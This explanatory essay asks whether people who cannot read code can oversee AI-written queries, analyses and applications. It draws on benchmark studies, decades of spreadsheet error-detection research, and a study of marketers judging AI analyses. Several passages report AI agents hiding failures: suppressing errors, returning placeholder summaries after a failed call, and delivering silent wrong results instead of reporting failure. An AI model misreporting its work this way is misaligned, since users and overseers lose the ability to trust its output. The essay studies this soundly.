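# Can people who cannot read code oversee AI-generated queries and programs?

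## What a person who cannot read code is asked to check

End-user programming is programming by people who need the programs for their own work but do not program for a living. For decades it mostly meant spreadsheets. A nurse who writes a formula to work out staffing levels is programming in this sense. Now she can describe what she wants in ordinary language, and an AI system will write the formula, or a database query, a statistical analysis or a complete application. She knew what she had typed when she wrote the formula herself, but she may be unable to read any of the AI system's program, and she still has to decide whether to rely on it.

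A non-programmer here is a person who cannot read the code they rely on. Such people may know their own field extremely well (a nurse knows what a plausible staffing level is), and much of the hope that they can oversee AI rests on that knowledge. Their ability to do so also matters to AI developers, who train and evaluate their systems partly on human judgements. A growing share of the work being judged is too hard for the judges to check without help. Methods for getting sound judgements despite this are called scalable oversight, and a non-programmer judging an AI-written query is one of the simplest cases.

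### From a request to an answer

A database holds its data in tables, which look much like spreadsheets. Each row stands for one thing, such as a student, and each column for one fact about it, such as a first name. Most databases spread their data over several tables and connect them with identification numbers. SQL is the usual language for requesting data from such a database, and a single request is called a query.

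The software passes a person's plain-language request to a language model, together with a description of the database's tables. The model writes a query, the database runs it, and the software turns the resulting rows into a number, a list or a chart. Many current systems are agents, which repeat these steps on their own, inspecting intermediate results and rewriting code that crashes. The person sees the answer at the end, usually with a few sentences of explanation and perhaps a button that shows the code.

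Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, give a case small enough to follow by hand. Someone asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. In a simplified version of the database, one table lists the students:

| id | first_name | last_name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Jones |
| 2 | Alice | Smith |
| 3 | Ben | Okoro |

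Another lists the pets, with the number of the student who owns each:

| owner_id | kind |
|---|---|
| 1 | dog |
| 2 | cat |
| 3 | cat |
| 3 | dog |

The wrong query collects the first names of cat owners, then the first names of dog owners, and keeps the names that appear on both lists:

```sql
SELECT first_name FROM students
  JOIN pets ON pets.owner_id = students.id WHERE kind = 'cat'
INTERSECT
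SELECT first_name FROM students
  JOIN pets ON pets.owner_id = students.id WHERE kind = 'dog';
```

Its result is Alice and Ben. Alice Smith puts "Alice" on the cat list and Alice Jones puts "Alice" on the dog list, although neither of them owns both animals. The right query compares the students themselves, by number, and looks up their first names only afterwards:

```sql
SELECT first_name FROM students
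WHERE id IN (SELECT owner_id FROM pets WHERE kind = 'cat')
  AND id IN (SELECT owner_id FROM pets WHERE kind = 'dog');
```

Its result is Ben. In a school where no two students share a first name, the two queries would always return the same results, so the wrong one could stay in use for years before a second Alice enrolled. Zhong and colleagues remark that even experts struggle to pick out the faulty query by eye. A non-programmer has less to go on, with only two ordinary names and an explanation ("students who own both a cat and a dog") that would fit either query.

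### Four ways to be wrong

The cat-and-dog query contains a coding error. The approach is sound (find the cat owners, find the dog owners, and keep the people in both groups), but the code does not carry it out.

In an intent error, by contrast, the program correctly answers a different question from the one the person meant. Zhong and colleagues found one in Spider, a standard set of database questions with answers written by human experts. The question was which recording company is the oldest, but the table gives founding years only for orchestras, and the experts' query returns the company that records the oldest orchestra.

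A method error is an unsound approach to a correctly understood question, such as using the wrong statistic or comparison. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-written analyses that gave extra weight to the observations with the most estimation error.

An omission leaves something out, so nothing on the screen looks wrong. Another Spider query, meant to list singers with the number of concerts each has given, drops every singer who has given none. The remaining rows are all correct. An omission may come from a misread request, a poor method or a slip in the code. It needs its own name because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing, and checking each item on the list will not help with that.

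### What shows on the screen

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 runs in which an AI data-analysis agent had scored zero. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result and did not report a failure. One task called for two top-five rankings side by side. The agent paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other and returned a table of 25 rows. Someone who knew that the answer should have five rows could have caught the error at a glance. In another run, the agent lost a whole year of data while combining two tables, which is much harder to notice unless the reader counts the years.

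More of a whole application is out of the user's sight. A user can look at a page, press a button or add up a total, but cannot see whether strangers can read customers' records, whether a usable backup exists, or how the program will handle a rare input. In 2025, researchers at DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools and sorted the hundreds of failures they found into nine patterns. A few failures were obvious, such as a calendar displayed as one long vertical line. Another was visible only in some cases. A shop's rule was 10% off orders over $40, but the agent took 10% off individual items over $40. A shopkeeper who tests the program with one $60 item gets the right price, $54, under either rule. The error shows up only with a basket such as two $25 items.

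Other failures were invisible on the page or produced misleading output. In a diary application, the button for an AI-written summary produced a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day", because the agent had used a placeholder instead of a real access key and the call to the AI service had failed. Another agent gave ordinary users answers drawn from a private codebase meant for administrators. DAPLab concluded that the agents favoured code that runs over code that is correct, and repeatedly suppressed errors that they should have shown to the user. The researchers give no failure rates, and the tools they used are now a year old, so their list is better evidence of what kinds of failure occur than of how common each kind is.

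Newer models still fail in ways that a first look cannot reveal. *ArrivalBench* (2026) tests whether data pipelines, programs that regularly collect and process incoming data, stay correct when data arrives late, twice or out of order. Pipelines written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 silently went wrong at a rate of 16.7%, and those by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.0%. Adding a paragraph to the request that warned of these hazards brought both measured rates to zero, though with this sample the true rate could still be as high as 7.5%. The warning is easy to add for anyone who knows that data can arrive twice, but a person who has never built a pipeline has little reason to think of it.

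### Counting catches and misses

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 outputs from an AI system, 20 of which are wrong. If she rejects 12 of the wrong outputs, her detection rate, the share of errors she finds, is 60%. The 8 wrong outputs she accepts are misses, which some papers call false positives. She also rejects 8 correct outputs, which are false alarms. Detection rates mean little without false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected all 100 outputs would find every error but also reject the 80 correct outputs.

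After checking, she relies on 80 outputs, of which 8 are wrong. That error rate of one in ten is better than the original one in five, but still not safe. If the AI system had made only 5 errors, she would have missed 2 at the same detection rate. Her risk therefore depends on both how well she checks and how often the system is wrong.

### Who checks, and how

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) give the best recent picture of checking habits in *From Prompting to Verification*, a survey of people who practise "vibe coding", which means building software by prompting an AI system, judging the result mainly by running it, and prompting again when it fails. They collected 181 responses in early 2026 through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and kept 162 after removing incomplete and implausibly fast ones. Participants classified themselves as non-developers with no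 formal programming training, novices or professionals, with 54 in each group, and rated statements about their habits on a five-point scale.

About 45% of the professionals reported that they always check AI-generated code before using it. Among novices, the most common answer was "often", also at about 45%. Non-developers' answers were spread over the lower frequencies, and they were the only group in which anyone reported never checking. When something broke, non-developers were more likely than professionals to prompt again instead of debugging by hand, and more likely to give up because they could not understand the code.

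Yet all three groups tended to agree that the code sometimes looks correct but behaves incorrectly when run. Fawzy and colleagues call this a perception-action gap, in which awareness of the risks is widespread but the ability to act on them depends on experience. They offer it as a hypothesis because they had only self-reports of behaviour. Their questions about risk were also general, and a person can agree that AI code is fragile without realising that it might expose a customer database.

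The professionals in the survey were not especially careful either. In every group, the typical participant agreed that they usually run the code once to see if it works, and that they ask the AI system to find or fix its own mistakes. Once the researchers adjusted for how long people had used the tools and how many hours they coded with and without AI, group membership no longer predicted checking, but time spent coding without AI did. Practice may therefore matter more than job title. But with only 162 people, the estimates are imprecise. The data would still fit professionals having anywhere from slightly lower odds to more than twice the odds of checking more often than non-developers with the same practice.

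Non-developers agreed about as readily as professionals that they test or review code carefully before use. For someone who cannot read code, checking presumably means clicking through the application and looking at the output, which would reveal the vertical calendar but not the exposed codebase.

### How often current systems are wrong

Published error rates range from a few per cent to well over half, depending on what the testers asked for.

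The best-known test for questions to a single database is BIRD, which scores a system by whether its query returns the same data as a reference query. In June 2026 Google's Gemini-SQL2 led with 80.04%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at about 72.8%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. BIRD lists a score of 92.96% for data engineers and database students. On XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, which uses larger business databases, the top system had reached 90.31% by May.

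These scores are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) had experts check the human-written questions and reference answers. They found errors in 52.8% of a commonly used subset of BIRD and 62.8% of the Snowflake version of Spider 2.0, on which the leading system scored 90.31%. If the 62.8% error rate holds across the whole Snowflake test, more than half of its questions are flawed but were still marked correct for the leading system. Some of those marks may be deserved, but the leaderboard doesn't show which.

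Agents score lower on messier data. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, interviewed six companies about their data and then wrote 104 questions that require an agent to combine several databases with mismatched identifiers and facts contained in free text. The best agent was right on the first attempt 57% of the time. The study tested GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries, which newer models have since overtaken. Agents did better in *SynthCorp*, a Google study in which Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) simulated whole companies, including their memos and policy documents. Leading agents matched the reference answer in up to 94% of runs. Agents that saw only the structure of the tables, and not the documents, failed because the tables did not contain rules such as which sales count as revenue. A non-programmer at the company may well know that rule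 but may not realise that the agent does not.

Results look worse for spreadsheets, partly because of how the test was built. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) collected 70 requests from professionals about real or realistic workbooks and passed an answer only if it met every one of about 11 criteria. In late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon led this test with 43.1% of attempts fully correct, according to the results page for Surge AI's *DAYJOB* and its sister tests. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 32.9% and 29.7%. These are not rates for everyday requests, because the professionals started from tasks on which AI had already failed them. Asked for the codes that mark housebound patients in a medical dataset, GPT-6 Astra returned three of the eight, each with the right value. A user could verify all three without learning that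 five were missing. Agents also struggle to build workbooks from scratch. *MBABench* (2026) reports that even the strongest fell short of basic professional standards in finance, and that performance dropped sharply beyond a few chained calculations.

Yan and colleagues offer the most useful breakdown of failures in data analysis. The agent they audited delivered silent errors in 405 of 1,054 tasks and nothing in 84. It ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is well below the best models, so the totals overstate what a user of a leading system would meet. The comparison with RADAR, their own system, is more informative. RADAR ran on the same model but searched the source files differently and checked operations automatically as it worked. It failed to deliver in only 24 tasks, 71% fewer, but still made 289 silent errors, only 29% fewer. It therefore avoided most of the failures that any user would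 notice, but a much smaller share of the silent errors. *CODA-BENCH* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the stronger of two models crashed less often and the largest share of its failures, 44%, came from faulty analysis logic.

A percentage of correct answers also doesn't show how much attempts can vary. Perrett and colleagues asked ChatGPT Codex 5.2, another older model, twenty times to write a script that estimates the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets, as teams of statisticians had done in a 2016 competition. Three scripts did not run. Eight performed about as well as the middling human entries. Five were wildly off because of method errors. Two of those five were off by more than 100 billion standard deviations (0.8 would count as a large effect), which anyone would question. But another was typically off by about three standard deviations, which a reader without statistics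 might take for a striking discovery. A person who asks once gets only one of these scripts and cannot compare it with the others.

Above all, the tests do not involve a user. Test writers word the questions carefully and remove any ambiguity they find, because marking requires one right answer. This excludes many of the requests most likely to end in an intent error. Ma and colleagues excluded all open-ended questions, such as a manager asking why sales are going down, although such questions were common among the companies they studied.

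## How often people find errors in spreadsheets

Research on how well people check calculations goes back to the 1980s and mostly concerns spreadsheets. Some cells in a spreadsheet hold typed-in numbers, and others hold formulas that calculate from other cells. For example, `=B2*C2` multiplies the contents of B2 and C2. The screen shows the results, and a user has to click on a cell to see its formula. A wrong formula usually gives an ordinary-looking number, so most spreadsheet errors produce no warning, like the errors Yan and colleagues found in AI-written analyses. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii ran many of the experiments and has collected the results of many others.

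### Three kinds of study

Auditors check spreadsheets that organisations actually use and count the errors they find. Nobody knows the total number of errors in these spreadsheets, so the count is a minimum and cannot show what share the auditors caught.

In a building experiment, participants make a spreadsheet from a written problem with a known answer. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, used a problem that asks for a bid to build a wall 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick, in either lava rock or brick. A crew of two will work three eight-hour days at $10 an hour each. Fringe benefits add 20% to wages, and the bid must add a 30% profit margin to the cost. Researchers compare each spreadsheet with the right answer, so they can count every error. But the tasks are small, and most of the participants are students.

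Researchers measure the detection rate with inspection experiments, in which they plant a known number of errors in a spreadsheet and ask participants to find them. The result depends heavily on which errors they plant, and a deliberate error may be easier to spot than an accidental one.

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that in 14 experiments, 967 people building spreadsheets alone made errors in an average of 3.9% of cells. It also reports that audits lasting several days per spreadsheet found errors in 94% of 85 working spreadsheets. In nine inspection experiments with more than 1,000 people, participants found an average of 60% of the errors. The paper puts the rate for people inspecting software code alone at only 20% to 40%, but *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) put it at 40% to 60%, so the software figure is uncertain.

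On these averages, people get a cell right about 96 times in 100 but notice a wrong one only about 60 times in 100. The averages cover very different tasks. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists experiments in which people built spreadsheets, and the share of finished spreadsheets with at least one error ranged from 24% to 86%.

### How small error rates add up

An error rate of a few per cent sounds tolerable until the cells depend on each other. Suppose a final figure depends on *n* cells, and each has probability *e* of containing an error. A single cell is right with probability 1 − *e*, and all of them are right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. The probability that the final figure is wrong is therefore

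1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

| Error rate per cell | 25 linked cells | 100 linked cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 87% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% |

The formula assumes that every cell is equally likely to be wrong and that an error in one cell does not change the chance of an error in another. It also assumes that every cell affects the final figure, that errors never cancel out, and that nobody corrects them. A spreadsheet formula copied down a column counts once, because the copies usually repeat any error in the original.

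These assumptions don't hold for real spreadsheets. Some people make more errors than others, for instance, and one misunderstanding can cause errors in several cells. When errors cluster like this, more spreadsheets have no errors than the formula predicts.

The wall problem, whose model solution has 25 cells, allows a rough check of the formula. Panko's 2000 table shows that 102 undergraduates got 2.2% of cells wrong. At that rate, the formula predicts that 43% of their spreadsheets would contain an error, and 35% did. Seventeen MBA students with considerable experience of building spreadsheets at work got 1.1% of cells wrong, and the predicted and actual shares were both 24%. So the formula works fairly well for small spreadsheets, with some tendency to overestimate. It does not estimate how large the resulting error is.

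Most people underestimate how likely a spreadsheet is to contain an error. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko reports that many people, told that 5% of formulas are wrong, put the chance of at least one error in the spreadsheet at only 15% or 20%. With ten formulas, the chance is already 40%.

### Which errors people miss

People find some spreadsheet errors much more often than others, which an average detection rate doesn't show. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reproduces results from a 2004 master's thesis by Warren Anderson, who planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and asked 65 people to find them. The participants, who had used spreadsheets for an average of 6.8 years, found 37% of the errors on average. The table gives most of the results.

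| Planted error | Participants who found it |
|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% |
| Sum includes extra cells | 57% |
| Formula calculates in the wrong order | 57% |
| Formula contains 25 instead of the cell C25 | 55% |
| Formula uses an incomplete range of cells | 52% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% |
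| Formula sums values that it should not | 17% |
| Number stored as text | 15% |
| Error in a function that counts cells | 8% |
| Error in a function that looks up a value in a table | 6% |
| Year-2000 date problem | 2% |

Fewer than 10% of the participants found the errors in the last three rows. Seven of the 15 errors (or of 14, by the count in Panko's 2016 summary) had detection rates below 40%. Four in ten participants missed even the easiest error, and nobody found all the errors.

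A number stored as text is hard to spot because the cell displays the right digits, even though a total may ignore them. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reports that a British school lost £30,000 because numbers entered as text made its budget too low. In Anderson's spreadsheet, automated checking tools found this error 82% of the time, and people found it 15% of the time. Averaged over all the errors, the tools' detection rate was only 27%.

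Missing items are even harder to find, because the inspector must know for herself what the spreadsheet should contain. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) gives the example of a company with ten important costs whose spreadsheet has no row for one of them.

The wall problem produced many omissions, most of them by participants who forgot the number of workers, days or hours in a day. For the brick wall, two workers for 24 hours at $10 an hour cost $480, or $576 with fringe benefits. The bricks cost another $480, and with the profit margin the bid comes to $1,372.80. Someone who forgets the second worker arrives at $998.40, which is 27% too low. Every formula in that spreadsheet can be correct as written, so an inspector will notice the omission only if she checks the crew size against the instructions.

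Anderson's results seem to contradict this, since errors of the type "omits a variable" had the highest detection rate. But the formula was still on the screen, where an inspector could compare it with its label and the numbers around it. Aurigemma and Panko point out that the experiment included few errors in which required logic was missing from the spreadsheet altogether.

Evidence on omissions therefore has to come from elsewhere, and it is limited. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko estimates that people detect 85% to 99% of slips such as typing errors, 40% to 60% of faulty formulas, and almost no errors in the overall model, including omissions. He calls the numbers rough. Anderson's participants found far fewer slips than he estimates, only 32% of typing errors in the data and 55% of those in a formula, so his estimate of about zero may also be unreliable.

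A better-documented comparison comes from Aurigemma and Panko's own experiment, which used errors people had made by accident. Business students had built 44 spreadsheets containing 97 errors, and other students inspected them, knowing only that a spreadsheet might or might not be correct. The inspectors found 56% of the errors, much the same as in experiments with planted errors. They found 69% of execution errors, in which the builder had the right plan but entered it wrongly, and 48% of planning errors, in which the plan itself was wrong. Planning errors, which resemble the method errors and many of the omissions in AI output, made up 84% of the total. Excel's built-in checker and a commercial tool were almost useless. Five students who already knew the location of the errors judged that the tools had flagged them usefully in 5 of 970 opportunities.

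Audits may miss most omissions. In one experiment where people built spreadsheets, 31% of errors were omissions, and in the wall problem, whose wording invited omissions, 53% were. But when Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) audited 50 spreadsheets in use at work for *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, only 13 of the 483 errors they recorded were omissions. People at work may leave out less than students do, but the auditors also had no contact with the people who had built the spreadsheets, so they had little way of knowing what was missing. AI reviewers have trouble with omissions too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that every AI system missed were all deletions.

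### Experience and confidence

In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (1993), Galletta, Abraham and colleagues gave 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students six small spreadsheets, each with up to two planted errors. The participants found about 55% of the errors, which the researchers regarded as simple and conspicuous. The accountants did better than the students on accounting errors. People with more spreadsheet expertise worked faster but were no better than novices at finding errors in formulas.

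Later results are mixed. Powell and colleagues' review describes a study by Purser and Chadwick in which experienced users found far more errors than novices, and one by Howe and Simkin in which no factor clearly explained who found which kinds of error. The accountants' advantage is encouraging for non-programmers because it came from knowledge of the subject.

People at every level of experience make errors when they build spreadsheets, and they rarely suspect it. In a 1987 experiment by Brown and Gould, nine highly experienced people each built three spreadsheets. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 63% contained errors, and all nine people made at least one error. On average, they said they were "quite confident" that their work was accurate.

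Panko's 2003 experiments measured this confidence. Thirty-five students, working alone, each built a two-year income forecast. Afterwards they estimated, on average, an 18% chance that they had made an error, but 86% had made one. When Panko showed one class the results and asked who thought they were among the few with a correct spreadsheet, well over half raised their hands.

A second experiment suggests how this comes about. Students put their chance of making an error at 49% on average before starting work, and at 38% after finishing. They had presumably found and fixed some errors, and took this as a sign that the work was now sound. Finding errors is also evidence of being prone to them, but people don't seem to take it that way. Panko notes that blackjack dealers, who handle thousands of hands without having to analyse them, judge their chances no better than lay people, while expert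 bridge players go over each hand and learn to judge their chances accurately. Someone who builds spreadsheets but never tests them is in the same position as the dealers.

Warnings may help people avoid errors. In the second experiment, Panko told about half of the students that 80% of people had previously made errors on a version of the cooker problem and 40% on the wall problem. About seven of the 28 warned students (25%) got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the other 27 (7%). The groups were small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, and most of the warned students still made errors.

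### Inspecting in groups

Groups of three find more errors than individuals, though fewer than a simple calculation from the individual rate would predict. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, asked 60 students to look for eight planted errors, first alone and then in 20 groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. Most of the gain came from the errors that individuals had found hardest to spot. A 1997 experiment on software by Johnson and Tjahjono showed a similar improvement from a lower start. Individuals found 23% of the errors, the average group of three found 44%, and the best group found 63%.

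If three inspectors each had an independent 63% chance of finding any given error, together they would find 95% of the errors. The same calculation gives 54% for the software experiment. The groups in both cases found fewer errors than calculated because people tend to overlook the same ones. Similarly, combining several different checks helps a user little if they all miss the same errors.

In their paper on auditing, Powell and colleagues interpret Panko's experiment as showing that the groups mostly pooled errors their members had already found. If so, the discussion contributed little, and three people working separately would find nearly as many errors if someone merged their lists.

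Groups also built better spreadsheets. On the cooker problem, 27% of groups of three made an error, compared with 86% of people working alone. The groups were still overconfident, estimating their chance of error at 13%.

### How much the errors matter

Powell, Baker and Lawson, who worked at Dartmouth College's business school, accept that errors are common in spreadsheets. In their review, they question how precisely anyone can estimate the error rate and how much can be concluded from experiments on students.

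Powell and colleagues' first complaint is that different audits count different things. British tax officials who examined 273 small-business spreadsheets reported only errors that led to more tax, and found them in about 11%. Other auditors counted any cell they had questions about. Panko had earlier reported an average error rate of 5.2% of cells, but Powell and colleagues showed that 30 of the 43 spreadsheets behind this average came from a single study of financial models. Its auditors had raised "issues" about 6.9% of the formulas in early versions. The builders later revised these versions an average of six times, so the 6.9% is not an error rate for finished spreadsheets.

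That study also supplied 30 of the 85 spreadsheets in Panko's 2016 figure. Excluding it lowers the share of spreadsheets with errors only from 94% to about 91%, so the broad finding still holds. The error rate per cell is more open to doubt, and in 2016 Panko instead cited rates of 1.2% to 2.5% from intensive inspections.

Their doubts about experiments are harder to settle. In an experiment, one person quickly makes a small spreadsheet that is never used. A working spreadsheet may have thousands of formulas and several authors, who use it for years and may correct it as they go. Most participants in inspection experiments had no training in looking for errors. A trained and motivated inspector might do better than 60%, but the size of a real spreadsheet would make the job harder.

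Powell and colleagues audited 50 working spreadsheets and found errors in 47, involving 1.79% of all formula cells. The largest category was hard-coding, which means typing a number such as a tax rate directly into a formula. The formula gives the right result until the rate changes, and many researchers consider hard-coding bad practice rather than an error. According to Panko, excluding it lowers the error rate to 0.9% of formula cells.

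In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) examined how errors affected the results of 25 spreadsheets from five organisations, and this time they interviewed the builders. The auditors raised 381 issues, and the interviews confirmed 117 of them as errors. Nine spreadsheets had no errors. Correcting 47 of the errors changed nothing, often because a formula referred to the wrong cell but the right cell held the same number. Correcting the other 70 changed a result. Where the auditors could work out a percentage, most of the changes were below 10%, but four were above 100%. The largest error exceeded $100 million.

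Fewer than a third of the issues that trained auditors raised turned out to be errors. Many of the others were poor practices or had a good explanation that only the builder knew. Panko's average detection rate has no matching false-alarm rate, and this result suggests that rate could be high when inspectors cannot ask what a formula is for.

Panko responds that the Dartmouth auditors missed errors. They spent an average of 3.25 hours on each of the 50 spreadsheets, while the commercial inspections behind his own figures took about a week of one person's time. Software inspectors find fewer errors when they read more than about 100 lines an hour. Aurigemma and Panko add that the auditors could not ask the builders what the spreadsheets were meant to do, which would have made planning errors particularly hard to see.

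The objection about time is strongest for the largest spreadsheets. The median spreadsheet had between 105 and 193 distinct formulas, depending on which software counted them, and an auditor could read those in an hour or two at the recommended speed. The lack of contact with the builders is a more serious problem. In the study of 25 spreadsheets, the researchers did have contact with the builders, and they found errors in 64% of the spreadsheets, well below 94%. However, the builders had volunteered, and the researchers had asked for spreadsheets that their builders understood well, so these spreadsheets may have been better than average.

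Neither side's audits can show what share of errors people find, because nobody knows how many errors the auditors missed. Estimates of that share still come from experiments. Powell and colleagues' evidence is mainly about how much harm a missed error does, which is often none and occasionally enormous. They suggest that the surviving errors tend to be minor because builders watch the most important results and correct what affects them. A program that an AI system has just written has not yet been checked in this way through months of use by someone who knows which figures matter.

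### What carries over to AI output

Participants in a typical inspection experiment could read the formulas, had the whole calculation in front of them, and knew that their job was to find errors. Someone who asks an AI system for a figure usually cannot read the code or see the whole calculation, and may not think to look for errors. This suggests that a detection rate of around 60% is closer to an upper limit for non-programmers than to a prediction of how they would perform.

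In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996) gave 113 MBA students a one-page spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Some could look at the formulas, and others saw only the numbers. The students found about half of the errors, and those with access to the formulas did no better. They may have made little use of the formulas, or the errors may have been visible in the numbers anyway. Either way, being unable to read code may hinder a reviewer less than it seems, if she can see the intermediate figures. A student who saw only numbers could still add up a column and compare the result with the total. The query in the pet example returned only "Alice" and "Ben", so a reviewer has no figures to check in this way.

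Errors in AI-generated work are probably harder for non-programmers to find than errors in human work. People find typing slips and misplaced references more easily than faulty plans, and an AI system presumably makes fewer such slips than a tired person does, so faulty plans probably make up a larger share of its errors. AI systems also easily produce long, well-formatted work, which people may trust too much. Panko describes a 1996 experiment by Reithel and colleagues in which people trusted a long, well-formatted spreadsheet substantially more than a short or untidy one, although a longer calculation has more places to go wrong.

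A domain expert checking a single answer has a much smaller task than an inspector checking a page of cells. If she already knows roughly what the answer should be, she can notice that it cannot be right without finding the faulty step. In *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko calls the lack of a known answer to compare against the most serious obstacle to testing spreadsheets, because most of them calculate something that nobody has worked out before. People often turn to AI systems for such calculations too. A contractor who has priced dozens of brick walls might well question a bid of $998 when the right one is $1,373. A homeowner who doesn't know what a wall should cost would have no reason to question it, and even the contractor would probably accept a bid that was $40 too low.

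## How often non-programmers find errors in AI-generated analyses

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed marketing and sales professionals a set of data analyses by an AI system and asked what was wrong with each one. They hid the code, so the participants, unlike most spreadsheet inspectors, could not see the calculation.

### Ten professionals and eight analyses

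The ten participants in the first survey worked in marketing, sales or business development in the US or the UK. All had degrees and used marketing data for business decisions at least once a month, but none had professional experience of programming or data science. Each judged eight analyses of the same data, 27 weeks of marketing and sales figures for a hypothetical television company. The analyses addressed broad questions that a manager might ask, such as what drives sales growth that lasts for several weeks.

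Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from 2024, wrote and ran the code for each analysis, then wrote a plain-language explanation of its methods and results. Virk and Liu checked every explanation against the code and corrected any errors, so their participants probably read more accurate explanations than most users get.

The researchers also tried to rule out carelessness and misplaced trust. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes, some of which might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. The three best performers would receive a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

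Even so, participants did not find any flaw consistently, and many flaws were found by only one person. The flaws that nobody noticed included some that Virk and Liu called safety-critical, meaning that they could lead directly to a poor decision.

The clearest result concerned a flaw in a pricing analysis. The AI system was asked to work out how far sales would rise above their average if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. It should have compared predicted sales at many prices across that range, but it predicted sales only at $1,000, so a manager who relied on its answer would not know whether $900 or $1,150 would have been better. Five of the ten participants noticed the flaw. Spotting it required no knowledge of statistics, because the request gave a range of prices and the explanation mentioned only one.

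Another request was to explain why sales spiked on certain dates. Most participants did not notice that the AI system's answer failed to consider holidays, which a marketer would normally think of first. In general, participants criticised what the explanations contained more often than what they left out. When the task was to add variables that might help predict sales, for instance, nobody named the ones the AI system should have added.

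Participants reacted very differently to the same text. In one analysis, the AI system compared two ways of predicting sales and preferred the one with the lower mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales. That error was about 134 million. Its square root, about 11,600, is roughly the size of a typical error in the original units, but a reader would still need to know normal weekly sales to judge whether that is acceptable. A chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results", while a marketing associate saw no obvious flaw in the method and thought comparing two models was productive.

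These results do not give an overall detection rate, because Virk and Liu did not plant the flaws. They listed only the flaws that they or the participants noticed, so there may be others that everyone missed. Some of the listed flaws are also debatable. None of the ten participants objected when the AI system, asked to find the best levels of advertising and other marketing activity, considered only levels that the company had tried before. Virk and Liu count this as a flaw because spending more than ever before is an obvious strategy. But the request asked for "reasonable ranges", and 27 weeks of data provide little evidence about spending levels that the company has never tried.

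The study gives no false-alarm rate either. Every analysis had at least one flaw, so participants never had the chance to reject a sound one. But some of their criticisms were mistaken. One participant thought the AI system should have used more of the data to test its model than to build it, the reverse of normal practice.

### Separating the steps and adding alternatives

Virk and Liu suggested that readers may miss an error because they overlook a decision in the middle of a paragraph, or because they notice the decision but accept it when no alternative comes to mind. They tested both explanations in a second survey, with a new set of AI-generated analyses and 18 new participants who met the same criteria.

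Each participant judged four analyses with the steps separated under headings, and four that also listed two plausible alternatives for each step. Nine people saw each version of each analysis. In one analysis, the AI system had tested only one price. Eight of the nine people who saw the version without alternatives noticed this, compared with four of the nine who saw the version with them.

The alternatives had mixed effects. They seem to have hindered participants when they were technical and the real flaw was simple, as in the pricing task. On four of the eight tasks, however, the participants who saw alternatives found by far the most flaws. Those flaws were not directly related to the alternatives, so Virk and Liu suggest that the lists may have helped by making people think harder. When an alternative did point directly to a shortcoming, it often made little difference. Some participants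 recognised it as an improvement on what the AI system had done and others did not, and neither their professional experience nor the time they spent explained the difference.

### What nine or ten people can show

Small samples are enough to rule out reliable detection. If 90% of such professionals could spot the pricing flaw, the chance that five or more out of ten would miss it is about 1 in 600. The participants had a warning, a bonus and an accurate explanation, so the study's conditions are unlikely to explain their misses.

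The same samples give only a very rough estimate of the exact rate. If five out of ten people find a flaw, the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from 19% to 81%. If none of the ten find it, the interval still extends up to 31%.

These results also do not establish that separated steps help or that alternatives hurt. If alternatives had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one between eight of nine and four of nine would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The pricing flaw was the only one whose detection improved substantially with formatting alone, and when many flaws are compared, one is likely to show a large difference by chance.

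More importantly, the study excluded errors that exist only in the code. The AI system rewrote its code until it ran, and Virk and Liu made sure the explanation described what the code did. In ordinary use, an explanation may describe a sound calculation that the code does not perform, as with the cat-and-dog query. The results therefore apply to method errors and omissions that an attentive reader could in principle notice.

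### Evidence from other reviewers

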